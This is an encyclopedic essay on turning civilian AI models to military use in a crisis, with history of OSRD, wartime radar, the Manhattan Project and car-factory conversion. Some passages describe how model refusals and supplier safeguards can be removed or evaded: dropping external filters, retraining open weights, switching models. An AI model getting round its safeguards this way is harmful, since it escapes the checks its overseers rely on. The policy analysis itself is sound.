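# Turning civilian AI systems to military use in an international crisis

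## What turning a civilian AI system to military use involves

Armed forces and security agencies convert civilian AI systems to military use when they adopt models and services that companies built mainly for ordinary customers. Governments at war put factories, scientists and census records to military use long before AI existed. The practice drew wide attention with AI in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, over the company's limits on military use. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argued that the dispute exposed a structural problem, in which a supplier's rules limit what a state can do once its military work includes a privately run model.

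Three questions matter in any such episode: how soon after the crisis the system is first put to military or security use, who can refuse that use, and what happens to each safeguard. A safeguard is any limit on use, whether it comes from a statute, a contract, a technical design or an institution's procedures.

### Civilian systems, conversion and crisis

A civilian AI system is an AI model or service built and sold mainly for ordinary commercial or public use. Conversion means turning such a system, a factory or a body of data to military or security use. A sudden crisis is an event, such as an invasion, terrorist attack or outbreak of war, that within days or weeks makes a government want capabilities it had not arranged to have.

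Weapons and software made for armed forces from the start, such as a missile's guidance program, fall outside the subject because they need no conversion. A single product can, however, contain both military and civilian software. Palantir built the Maven Smart System for the US military to combine intelligence data and help select targets, but a language model plugged into it may be much the same one that drafts letters for an insurance office.

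Conversion can also happen without anyone transferring equipment. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for managing emergencies, describes dual use (technology having both civilian and military applications) as a movement of data, expertise, routines and categories from one setting to another. In one of its examples, a system for mapping floods later supports border surveillance, and a label that once identified people to rescue is later used for security threats.

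Large language models are easier to move between settings than most technology. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the predictions improve, and then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. This training gives the model a general skill with language, so a hospital can summarize patient notes with the same weights that a military headquarters uses to summarize intelligence reports. The two uses differ in the documents the model receives, the instructions it is given and the tools attached to it.

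### Five things that may have to change

The first layer is the legal right to use the system. Statutes govern what an army or an intelligence service may do, which personal data a company may hand over, and which technology may cross a border. The legislature passes these statutes, courts interpret them, and the executive often holds emergency powers that the legislature granted in advance. Many conversions require no change in the law, because ordinary procurement law already lets a defense ministry buy software.

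AI companies commonly include a usage policy in their contracts, which sets out what a customer may not do with the model. The supplier writes the policy, the customer accepts it or negotiates, and either side can refuse the deal unless a law compels the supplier to deliver. A clause permitting "any lawful use" removes the supplier's own limits, leaving only legal ones. The maker of an open-weight model cannot cut off access, because anyone can use the published parameters to run or retrain the model without the maker's permission.

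Secure hosting is the third. Civilian customers usually reach a model over the internet, on servers run by the supplier or a cloud company. Secret work needs separate computers approved by a government security authority, so control passes partly to that authority and partly to whoever operates the machines. The supplier may then see little of what its users ask, but it can negotiate to keep some control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes" but restricts how they are hosted. OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud, runs its own safety software around them and declines to put them on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone.

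Fourth, someone has to connect the model to military data and tools. A newly supplied model has no access to last night's satellite pictures or a brigade's fuel levels. The military controls access to the data, and a contractor often writes the software that links it to the model. This connecting layer determines how directly the model can influence a decision. Wei and Shu want the state to own it. In their design, outside models supply only analysis, while state-controlled software picks the model for each task, applies the rules, keeps the logs and blocks any serious action until an authorized person approves it. They have not built or tested the design, but it suggests asking of any conversion whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

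The fifth is the model's behavior, including its refusals. Anyone with the skill can change the training of an open-weight model, but only the developer can do so for a closed one. Civilian developers consider reticence about war a merit, whereas an army would consider it a defect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, treats specific military knowledge as harmful in a model for the general public, and reports that the open model Apertus gave no useful information of this kind in the cases tried.

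Refusals are a bigger obstacle for some military questions than for others. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested a range of commercial and open models on the law of war and rules of engagement. Their average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, and none refused more than 1.7% of the questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 general-purpose models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The veterans wrote questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask, deliberately choosing ones likely to trigger a refusal. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so has an interest in the finding. The two results are still consistent, because civilian models readily explain the rules that govern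 force, while many of them refuse questions about violence, terrorism or military technology.

Training a model on military material does not by itself get it to answer military questions. EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the original. A second EdgeRunner military model, built on a model from the French firm Mistral, answered 63.7%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank replies 12.8% of the time. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute blanks like these to filters that run outside the model, which a supplier could remove far more easily than it could retrain the model.

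A supplier still has influence after it signs a contract, and Wei and Shu list five ways this happens. The supplier can write restrictions into the terms or the model, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw. It may know why the model refused something when the operator cannot find out. Staff who use one product for long enough also start to expect only what that product will do. All of this follows from the ordinary business of selling software and doesn't require ill will.

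### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a language-model service that plans deliveries for supermarket chains. It reads orders, forecasts demand and assigns trucks. A war breaks out on the country's border, and the army wants the service to plan the movement of food, blood, fuel and ammunition to the front.

The army needs no new legal right, because it may already buy planning software. If it also wanted the supermarkets' shipping records, to learn where trucks and stocks are, data protection law might prevent this. The contract needs a small change because the company's usage policy forbids "weapons-related" work, which arguably includes planning shipments of shells, though clearly not of blood. The army and the company therefore have to agree on an exception.

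Hosting has to change completely. A table of fuel deliveries by date and place cannot sit on a commercial server, because an enemy could use it to work out where the next attack will come from. The data connection also has to change, and this probably takes up most of the engineers' time, since army depots record their stocks in different formats and under different codes from supermarkets. The model's behavior needs only minor changes. It may refuse a query that mentions explosives, and it has learned to choose the cheapest route when the army would rather have the one least likely to come under fire.

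Suppose that, a month later, an officer asks the same system to work out which enemy supply trucks to strike first. This second step is technically small, since the engineers keep the same hosting and weights and add one more source of data. But it crosses more limits than the first. The contract exception for deliveries does not cover the request, the law of armed conflict now bears on every answer, and the model may well refuse.

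### How a government obtains the capability

The least coercive route is a gift. A company may lend its service free when a war begins, and can later withdraw it. A laboratory may publish a model's weights for everyone, including armies, but cannot then take them back. Governments normally buy the system, though the seller may refuse or set conditions. Buying can be quick if the government already has a contract it can extend.

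A priority order requires a company to fill the government's order before those of its other customers, though the company is still paid. In the United States, the main legal basis for such orders is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

Other compulsion includes court orders to hand over records and conditions that regulators attach to licenses. This kind of pressure neither changes the order in which a firm serves its customers nor takes its property. The Pentagon can also threaten a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which excludes the supplier from certain defense work. In a requisition, the state takes or commandeers the property or service, usually with compensation. The owner's refusal then has no legal force, but its cooperation may still matter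 a good deal, because seizing a model's weights does not give the state the engineers who keep the service running.

These routes can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that agrees to sell under threat of compulsion has, on paper, made an ordinary sale. Whether it could have refused depends on what would have happened to it if it had.

### A scale for safeguards

Six terms describe what a crisis does to a safeguard. The examples continue the delivery service.

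| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The limit binds military users as it bound everyone before | The model still declines to choose targets |
| Narrowed | The limit stands but covers less | "Weapons-related" work no longer includes transport |
| Waived | Whoever may enforce the limit agrees not to, for one user or one period | The company exempts the army until the fighting ends |
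| Repealed | The body that made the limit removes it | The company deletes the clause for all customers |
| Evaded | The limit stands unchanged and the use goes on around it | The army runs an open-weight model instead |
| Restored later | A limit that had weakened or gone comes back after the crisis | The exemption lapses and the old clause applies again |

The last outcome always follows one of the others, so a single safeguard can have two entries. Evasion is the hardest to detect because it leaves the text of the rule unchanged.

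### The case for speed and the case for limits

One argument for fast conversion is that delay can do more harm in a crisis. Lawson, in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, notes that a court that wrongly insists on a warrant before a drug raid does modest harm, while the same mistake before a raid on people plotting to destroy buildings in New York may do enormous harm. By the same reasoning, a rule that wrongly blocks a useful military tool would do more harm in wartime. Wei and Shu come close to making a second, democratic argument, that the state should decide what its tools are for, rather than a vendor, because the state is legally responsible for what its forces do. AI systems can also refuse to answer when an answer is most needed. The few refusals that *ARMOR 2025* recorded tended to concern questions such as when a soldier may open fire or how to handle a detainee.

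The opposing argument concerns how people behave under pressure. Stephen Holmes, a scholar of law and politics, points out in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that emergency manuals consist largely of rules drawn up in advance, like the instruction to put on one's own oxygen mask before a child's. His best-known example is from a hospital where his daughter needed an urgent transfusion. Two nurses read out the blood type from the bag and from her chart, then swapped the two and read them out again. The check took seconds and guarded against a common and fatal mistake.

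Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recounts the story in *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11* and replies that Holmes has it backwards, because rules suit routine, recurring situations and the emergencies that call for deference to the executive are not routine. His reply is only partly right when applied to AI. The war may be unlike any earlier one, but checking which version of a model is running, testing it on the new data and confirming who approves its output are the same tasks every time, so a checklist suits them as well as it suits a transfusion.

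Test results give some support to the case for limits. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found severe gaps in ability, and basic tactical judgment got much worse under the constraints of real deployment. Models scored high in *ARMOR 2025*, so the two results together suggest that a model can know the rules of engagement and still decide poorly in the field. Newer models may do better at both, but a government would have to test them to know.

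### Three accounts of emergency power

Scholars of emergency government disagree about how long the effects of a crisis last. Their theories concern detention, surveillance and economic controls, not AI, but each implies a forecast about safeguards.

Posner and his fellow law professor Adrian Vermeule hold that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) reproduces the core of their book *Terror in the Balance*, which argues that security and liberty trade off against each other, and that a rational government gives up some liberty when danger rises and restores it when danger falls. They argue that judges have less information than officials and may panic just as easily, so their intervention is as likely to do harm as good. Their earlier *Accommodating emergencies* rejects the idea that each crisis leaves the executive permanently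 stronger. It argues that such theories identify no mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling, and that long-run growth in executive power owes more to technology and population than to emergencies. On this account, the army's exemption from the "weapons-related" clause would meet little resistance at the start and would lapse after the war without anyone having to end it.

The forecast is harder to test because Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, also argue that emergencies free governments from a bad status quo. They credit the Civil War with emancipation and the Depression with social security, both lasting changes that they welcome. A wartime measure that survives therefore refutes them only if it survived for some reason other than its merits. *Foolish Deference*, a review from the Brennan Center, grants that their arguments against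 the rival theories are cogent but accuses them of "a certain legerdemain". Courts have also grown less deferential in at least one field. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency statute does not let the president impose tariffs (Somin 2026, *The Supreme Court Spurns a Presidential Power Grab*). A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment describes the ruling as the starkest sign yet of a wider shift in how judges treat emergency statutes. Because tariffs are so different from military operations, the ruling is weak evidence about how judges would treat military AI.

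Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, expects emergency measures to outlast the need for them unless the law makes them expire. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) he proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. By the last stage, a little over a fifth of the legislators can end the emergency by withholding their votes. If he is right, the delivery service's exemption will end on time if it has an end date and renewal gets harder, and will otherwise outlast the need for it.

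American experience supports the pessimistic half of that forecast. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including President Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents keep renewing them. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, and notes that both houses voted in 2019 to end one of them but the president vetoed the resolution. In practice, Congress needs a veto-proof majority to stop an emergency, according to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*. Under the act, those who want to end an emergency must find the votes, whereas Ackerman would put that burden on those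 who want to continue it.

The economic historian Robert Higgs predicts a ratchet effect, in which government powers grow in a crisis and then shrink only part of the way back. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) describes the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule find missing. Opportunists inside and outside the state use the crisis to create agencies, laws and precedents, some of which outlast it, and the public's expectations of government change. For the delivery service, this means that the clause might return in some form while the army's new AI office, the secure servers and the supplier's defense contracts all stay. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib, objects that Sweden avoided both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Sweden's case is evidence against war as the main cause of big government,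 but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a particular wartime office or permission tends to survive.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* gives a rough indication of how often emergency powers end. Of the first 33 emergencies that presidents declared under the act, from November 1979 to September 2001, 23 have ended, nine continued as of June 2026 and the status of one is unclear. But in at least four of the 23 cases, the order that revoked the old emergency declared a new one on the same or a broader subject. Presidents declared six emergencies over export controls between 1983 and 2001, and the sixth is still in force. Anyone checking whether a wartime exemption for an AI model has ended should likewise examine the contract or policy that replaced it.

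## Civilian scientists in the Second World War

The United States turned its university and company laboratories to weapons work before it entered the Second World War. In early 1940 it had almost no system for doing this. The federal government funded little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture, and the Army and Navy made little use of civilian experts. Yet by October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists had joined war research, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022).

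### A civilian agency with its own money

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, led the effort. On June 12, 1940, with France about to fall, he showed President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on new weapons. Roosevelt approved it in less than fifteen minutes. To avoid waiting for Congress, he revived a dormant body from the First World War, the Council of National Defense, which issued the order creating the National Defense Research Committee on June 27. The money came from Roosevelt's emergency funds, and Bush later admitted that the maneuver was "an end run".

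Six of the committee's eight members were civilians, and the Army and Navy supplied one each. The committee had no laboratories and decided early on to pay other institutions to do the research. But its remit covered only research, so nobody was responsible for turning a working prototype into something a factory could make. It also did not cover military medicine. In June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to fill both gaps. Bush ran the new office, which absorbed the committee and got its money from Congress.

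OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third. By mid-1946 it had spent $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, on over 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat calculate that ten universities accounted for 61.5% of the total and ten companies for 12.5%. MIT alone had 23.1%, nearly all of it for radar, and Caltech had 16.6%, nearly all for rockets and guided missiles. Bush's colleagues expected complaints about this concentration but accepted it because they wanted contractors who could start with the fewest new staff and buildings. It also meant that a refusal by one or two universities would have mattered a great deal.

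### How a laboratory changed over

In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities to learn what staff and equipment they had and what they were working on. Specialist sections, in which civilian scientists met with officers, then drew up projects, each with a plan, a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on the projects every week, and Bush made the final decision. Review could take as little as a week. Contractors almost always began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

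The contract stated a problem in general terms and set a date for a final report, leaving the method to the scientists. It typically ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that good work would lead to an extension. The government reimbursed the contractor's costs, including a share of overhead, which was new at the time. Scientists remained civilians, and many stayed at their own universities.

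Patents caused the most trouble. The committee's first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign, because they could have been barred from using their own engineers' inventions while competitors held licenses. After long negotiations, the committee offered a second version, called the "long form". It gave the company first claim on the patent and the government a permanent, royalty-free license for military and national defense purposes. The committee had wanted a license covering every government use but failed to get it. The original clause, by then called the "short form", remained standard where the government had paid for most of the equipment and training, as it had for radar at MIT.

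Secrecy rules allowed divisions to tell each other only what the work required. The first recruits to the radar program at MIT signed secrecy agreements before they learned what the work was, so they could not discuss the job with outsiders before deciding whether to take it.

The last element was the draft. The Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards* records that the government granted thousands of deferments to experts on war research, but these were not always secure. In the spring of 1944 the Massachusetts draft director demanded fifty men from the MIT laboratory, and Bush had to intervene to keep them. Nobody compelled a university to sign a contract or a physicist to join a project, but a young man who quit could lose his deferment.

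### From the magnetron to radar on patrol

Radar finds an object by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Shorter waves give a sharper picture and need a smaller antenna, which matters in an aircraft. In 1940 American researchers wanted to use microwaves about ten centimeters long, but their best generator produced roughly one watt at that wavelength. In September a British scientific mission brought them the cavity magnetron, a microwave generator that produced about 15 kilowatts in tests at Bell Laboratories.

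The British visitors and the research committee's microwave section agreed on priorities over the last weekend of September, putting radar for night fighters first. They needed a central laboratory, which the committee had no authority to run. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the university's later defense research center, recounts that MIT's president, Karl Compton, was reluctant to host it because of what it might do to the campus. The section's members persuaded him. They called it the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think it was doing nuclear physics, which most people then considered too immature to affect the war.

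Work began around November 10, 1940, with some twenty scientists and no final contract. On January 4, 1941, a radar set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. Six days later the staff had a single antenna both sending and receiving, which any airborne radar would need. They first flew a set on March 10, in a B-18 bomber that the Army supplied. On another flight that month, the equipment detected surfaced submarines three miles away, although the laboratory had not made submarine detection a priority.

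Airborne radar for hunting submarines became the top priority after Pearl Harbor, when German submarines began sinking ships off the American coast. In January and February 1942, Army planes without radar attacked only four submarines in 8,000 hours of flying. That February, about 20 months after Roosevelt approved the committee and 17 months after the magnetron arrived, the laboratory began fitting its radar sets to ten B-18s. Google Arts & Culture describes a squadron of them hunting submarines from Jacksonville, Florida.

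Ground radar took longer. On December 17, 1941, the Army ordered fifty surveillance sets, five of which became the first microwave ground sets in combat when they landed in North Africa in November 1942. The laboratory had demonstrated automatic tracking for anti-aircraft guns in May 1941, and the Army ordered 1,256 sets of the resulting radar, the SCR-584, in April 1942. By the time the SCR-584 reached the front, the Germans had learned to jam its predecessor, but they were unprepared for the new set, according to a history published by the American Physical Society.

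Manufacturing caused much of the delay. A factory could copy a prototype exactly and still get a set that performed worse, so engineers often had to redesign it. In the meantime, the laboratory built small batches by hand and sent its own staff to the front to install them and train the operators. A converted AI model avoids the manufacturing problem, because a copy of its weights performs exactly like the original, but soldiers still have to learn what the system can do and when to distrust it.

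At its peak the laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory credits the wartime laboratory's airborne radar with turning the battle against the submarines in the Allies' favor. Submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 combined. Codebreaking, better escorts and longer-range aircraft also contributed to the decline in losses.

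### Civilian direction and freedom to publish

Civilians controlled radar research throughout the war, but not production. Lee DuBridge, who directed the MIT Radiation Laboratory, wrote afterwards that his staff tried to foresee what the services would need instead of waiting for requests, and often had to work hard to persuade them to accept the results. According to *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, a wartime report in The Harvard Crimson, Army and Navy experts took over once a model had been approved and the production contracts had gone out.

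With atomic fission, the civilians gave up the research as well. Bush's organization had paid for it since 1940, in about 100 contracts worth $19 million. In 1942 the leading scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five ways of making bomb material before anyone had proved that any of them worked. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, forwarded the plan to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army do the construction. On May 1, 1943, OSRD transferred its remaining fission work to the Army's Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Bush and Conant handed the program over voluntarily, because the next stage needed construction on a scale that a research office could not manage, and they stayed on as advisers.

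Contract terms had also tightened by then. Early fission contracts used the long-form patent clause, which favored the contractor. Companies had won this safeguard by refusing to sign in 1940. Once a bomb looked possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure ownership for the government. Every fission contractor agreed to switch to the short form, in effect retroactively, and no refusals are recorded.

Physicists began voluntarily withholding papers on fission in 1940, before the government required it. By the end of the war, OSRD's contractors had produced over 10,000 technical reports and about 2,500 scientific articles. OSRD's medical branch circulated its non-confidential findings among investigators, while the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on most nuclear patent applications. The freedom to publish returned quickly for radar research but not for nuclear weapons research. The Radiation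 Laboratory's staff set out much of what they had learned about radar in 28 volumes that became standard references.

### Scientists' say over the bomb

The research contracts gave scientists no veto over how the armed forces used their inventions, so those who wanted influence had to persuade officials. Vannevar Bush could see the president, but laboratory staff had to go through their superiors, and by 1945 the staff on the bomb project worked for General Leslie Groves.

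James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany, had joined the project's Chicago laboratory on the understanding that he could tell senior officials his views on the bomb's use. In June 1945 he and six colleagues wrote the Franck Report. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to observers from other countries in an uninhabited place instead of using it on Japan without warning. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control.

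Franck took the report to Washington. A panel of four physicists (Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) was advising the government on the same question, and it reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's understanding had secured him at most a hearing, and the panel's advice prevailed.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start atomic research in 1939, organized a petition to President Truman. In the final version, dated July 17, 1945, seventy people at the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, where Groves held it until August 1. It then went to the office of the secretary of war, and there is no evidence that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August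 6.

The petition might have failed even if Truman had seen it. The Allies published surrender terms on July 26, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could therefore have considered the petition's condition met, although the terms did not mention an atomic bomb. Scientists also disagreed about how to use the bomb. When Arthur Compton had 150 of the Chicago staff polled that July, 46%, the largest group, favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Respondents could read that option in more than one way.

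Individual scientists could still leave. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. The project continued without him, even though fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for its hurry.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the end of OSRD

Scientists had more success with Congress after the war than they had with the Army during it. The War Department's May–Johnson bill of October 1945 proposed a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and severe penalties for security breaches. Bush and Conant supported it. Many younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos feared permanent military control, so they formed associations and lobbied against the bill in Washington. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time commission of five civilians. McMahon's bill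 passed after senators added a committee through which the armed forces could follow and challenge the commission's work.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947. This restored civilian direction after three years and eight months, but the act also wrote the wartime restrictions on publishing into permanent law. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of the material for them. Such information was secret from the moment it existed unless the commission released it, and the maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death.

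OSRD closed after the war, which supports Posner and Vermeule's view that emergency measures can end when the danger does. The Radiation Laboratory shut on December 31, 1945, most of its staff went back to universities, and OSRD formally ended two years later. But the military kept funding universities. As OSRD wound down, Time magazine reported that scientists were finding new funding from the Army and Navy. The Navy admitted to research contracts worth $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago.

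Bush's report to the president, *Science, The Endless Frontier* (1945), called for a single civilian agency to fund basic research and included a section on preserving freedom of inquiry. While Congress debated the idea for five years, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health divided OSRD's fields among themselves. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) found that wartime contracts set off clusters of high-technology business whose effects persisted until at least the 1970s. This resembles the ratchet that Higgs describes, except that OSRD, the office created for the emergency, closed while the funding remained.

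### A Manhattan Project for AI

Several American proposals for AI have taken the Manhattan Project as a model. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar program to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for their supplies. A year later, President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research.

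Gross and Sampat, writing about climate change and COVID-19, argue that OSRD as a whole is often a better model than the Manhattan Project because it handled many problems for many users, while the Manhattan Project had one technical goal and one customer. Their reasoning applies to military AI because an army would want a language model for supply planning, intelligence, maintenance and much else, and each use would require changes in how people work, as radar did. The review commission's plan also resembles OSRD more than its title suggests, since it would pay companies under contract and leave them in charge of their laboratories.

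Universities in 1940 had few other sources of money on that scale, and fission had no commercial market. AI companies, however, have investors, paying customers and finished products, so a government would have less to offer a company that objected to its terms. A government in a hurry could adapt an existing model, which would probably give it a usable system much faster than the 17 months that radar took.

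In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. They say that a national race for superhuman AI would alarm China, that the data centers would be too large to hide, and that rivals might respond with sabotage. The history of the Manhattan Project supports part of this argument. The project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. No country attacked the American plants, however, so the project offers no precedent for the sabotage they warn of.

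Timing also affected how much say the scientists and companies had. By the time Franck and Szilard raised their objections, the Army owned the plants and the bomb was nearly ready. The companies that rejected the first patent clause in 1940 had not yet signed anything, and the government rewrote it. AI developers who want limits on military use are likewise in a stronger position before they hand over a model.

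## American car factories, 1940 to 1945

The American car industry took longer to convert than the laboratories did, largely because it was busy making cars for civilians. It sold 3.7 million in 1940, and its managers saw little reason to neglect those customers for weapons contracts that might end at any time. Twenty months passed between Germany's attack on France in May 1940 and the order that ended civilian car production. Within six months of that order, nearly the whole industry was doing war work.

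### Voluntary conversion

President Roosevelt relied on William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors in 1940 to join a revived advisory commission on defense. In January 1941 Knudsen became head of its successor, the Office of Production Management. Neither body could force a company to accept an order for military goods. According to Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, only 8% of the auto industry's workers had moved to defense production in 1940, while carmakers used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry. Defense work required new tools, factories and training that would be of little use after the war.

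In April 1941 Knudsen persuaded the companies to make about 20% fewer cars for six months, starting in August. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler accepted a cut of 21.5%, medium-sized firms accepted 15%, and small ones were exempt. The companies lost little, because Knudsen measured the cut against a year of record output. A rival agency, responsible for prices and civilian supply, then announced a compulsory cut of 50% without consulting him. The two agencies argued until Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43%, to run from August 1941 to July 1942. Meanwhile, the carmakers had rushed to build more cars before the limits took effect, which used up steel that tank factories would soon need.

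### Reuther's 500 planes a day

In December 1940, Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, proposed building 500 fighter planes a day in car factories. This would take six months' preparation, whereas new aircraft plants would take at least 18 months to start up. His plan survives in Wayne State University's *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940).

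Reuther's argument rested on idle capacity. Carmakers worked near their limit for a few months each year and then slowed down or closed, so over a full year they used about half of their capacity. Nash could have built its whole year's cars in 49½ working days. A body plant in Cleveland was using less than half the capacity of giant presses that cost at least $150,000 each and took years to replace. Reuther wanted to keep such machines and make only the new dies and fixtures they needed for aircraft parts. If the companies put off their next models for six months, 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics would be free to make these tools. A board of nine, with three members each from government, management and labor, would survey the plants and give each one a few parts to make.

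Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, told radio listeners that Britain could not wait two years for new engine factories. Critics replied that a car engine produced about 100 horsepower and a combat aircraft engine more than 1,000, with far less weight to spare. Forging hammers in car plants struck with 12,000 pounds, but aircraft engine parts needed 40,000. Critics also calculated that building 500 planes a day would take a million workers, while the car industry employed about 443,000. The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) reported that defense officials pointed to shortages of aluminum and machine tools. Knudsen's office noted that the government already had a program for bombers, the planes it needed most.

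Car executives also saw the proposal as another attempt to reduce their power over their own plants, according to The Nation's *Time for Another Reuther Plan*. But Jerome Frank, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Roosevelt that he and several colleagues had questioned Reuther for hours and been impressed. He urged a quick decision because the companies would start tooling for new models within weeks. Roosevelt passed the memo to Knudsen, and the government never adopted the plan.

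The companies probably understated how much of their plant they could convert. Estimates ranged from 15% to 50%, with the industry's own figures near the bottom. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the carmakers had supplied inaccurate data. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman noted that they changed their position only once they could no longer make cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies misled anyone on purpose. But Reuther's target of about 150,000 planes a year was also far too high. The whole country built 296,429 aircraft of every kind in the five years from July 1940.

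### The last civilian cars

After Pearl Harbor, Congress gave Roosevelt broad powers over the economy. On January 16, 1942, he created the War Production Board, led by Donald Nelson, to replace Knudsen's office. The board could restrict civilian output nationwide. At its first meeting, it decided that carmakers would stop building passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas. Nelson's order applied regardless of existing contracts, according to *War Industries*, a wire report from Washington that week.

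The industry still had some influence over when civilian production ended. The government first chose January 15 but moved the date to February 2 after more than 400 dealers met with a House committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). Chrysler and Studebaker built their last civilian cars on January 31. *The Last Pre-War Chryslers, Plymouths and Studebakers* dates the final Ford to February 2, while *Rationing on the Homefront* dates it to February 10. The government reserved about 520,000 new cars for doctors, police officers and other essential drivers.

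Orders of this kind, called limitation orders, capped or banned production of a civilian product. By the end of 1942, about 60 orders covered nearly 1,000 consumer goods. They did not formally require companies to make weapons, but companies that refused had little else to make. The car industry's defense work grew by 46% in the first two months after civilian car production stopped, and by July 95.1% of the industry was on war production.

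In the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a February conference with trade editors, Nelson said that industry had wasted "the golden months" before the war, partly because managers feared having too much capacity afterwards. There was no time left to install much new machinery, so he asked managers to find war work for the machines they had. One maker of orange squeezers, for example, was already producing gauges.

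The board also had to divide up scarce materials. Under the earlier system of priorities, the Army and Navy placed urgent orders without knowing whether the country had enough steel to fill them. From 1943 the board allotted fixed amounts of key materials to each service, which distributed them among its contractors. These controls lapsed after the war, but Congress created similar standing powers in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

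### The Detroit tank plant

In 1940 the United States had almost no tank industry, and the Army had 28 tanks ready for combat. Since 1938 the Army had been able to place small trial orders with companies so that they could learn to make a weapon before a war. Winchester estimated that such an order brought full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. Only two of these orders covered tanks, and neither did much to prepare a manufacturer.

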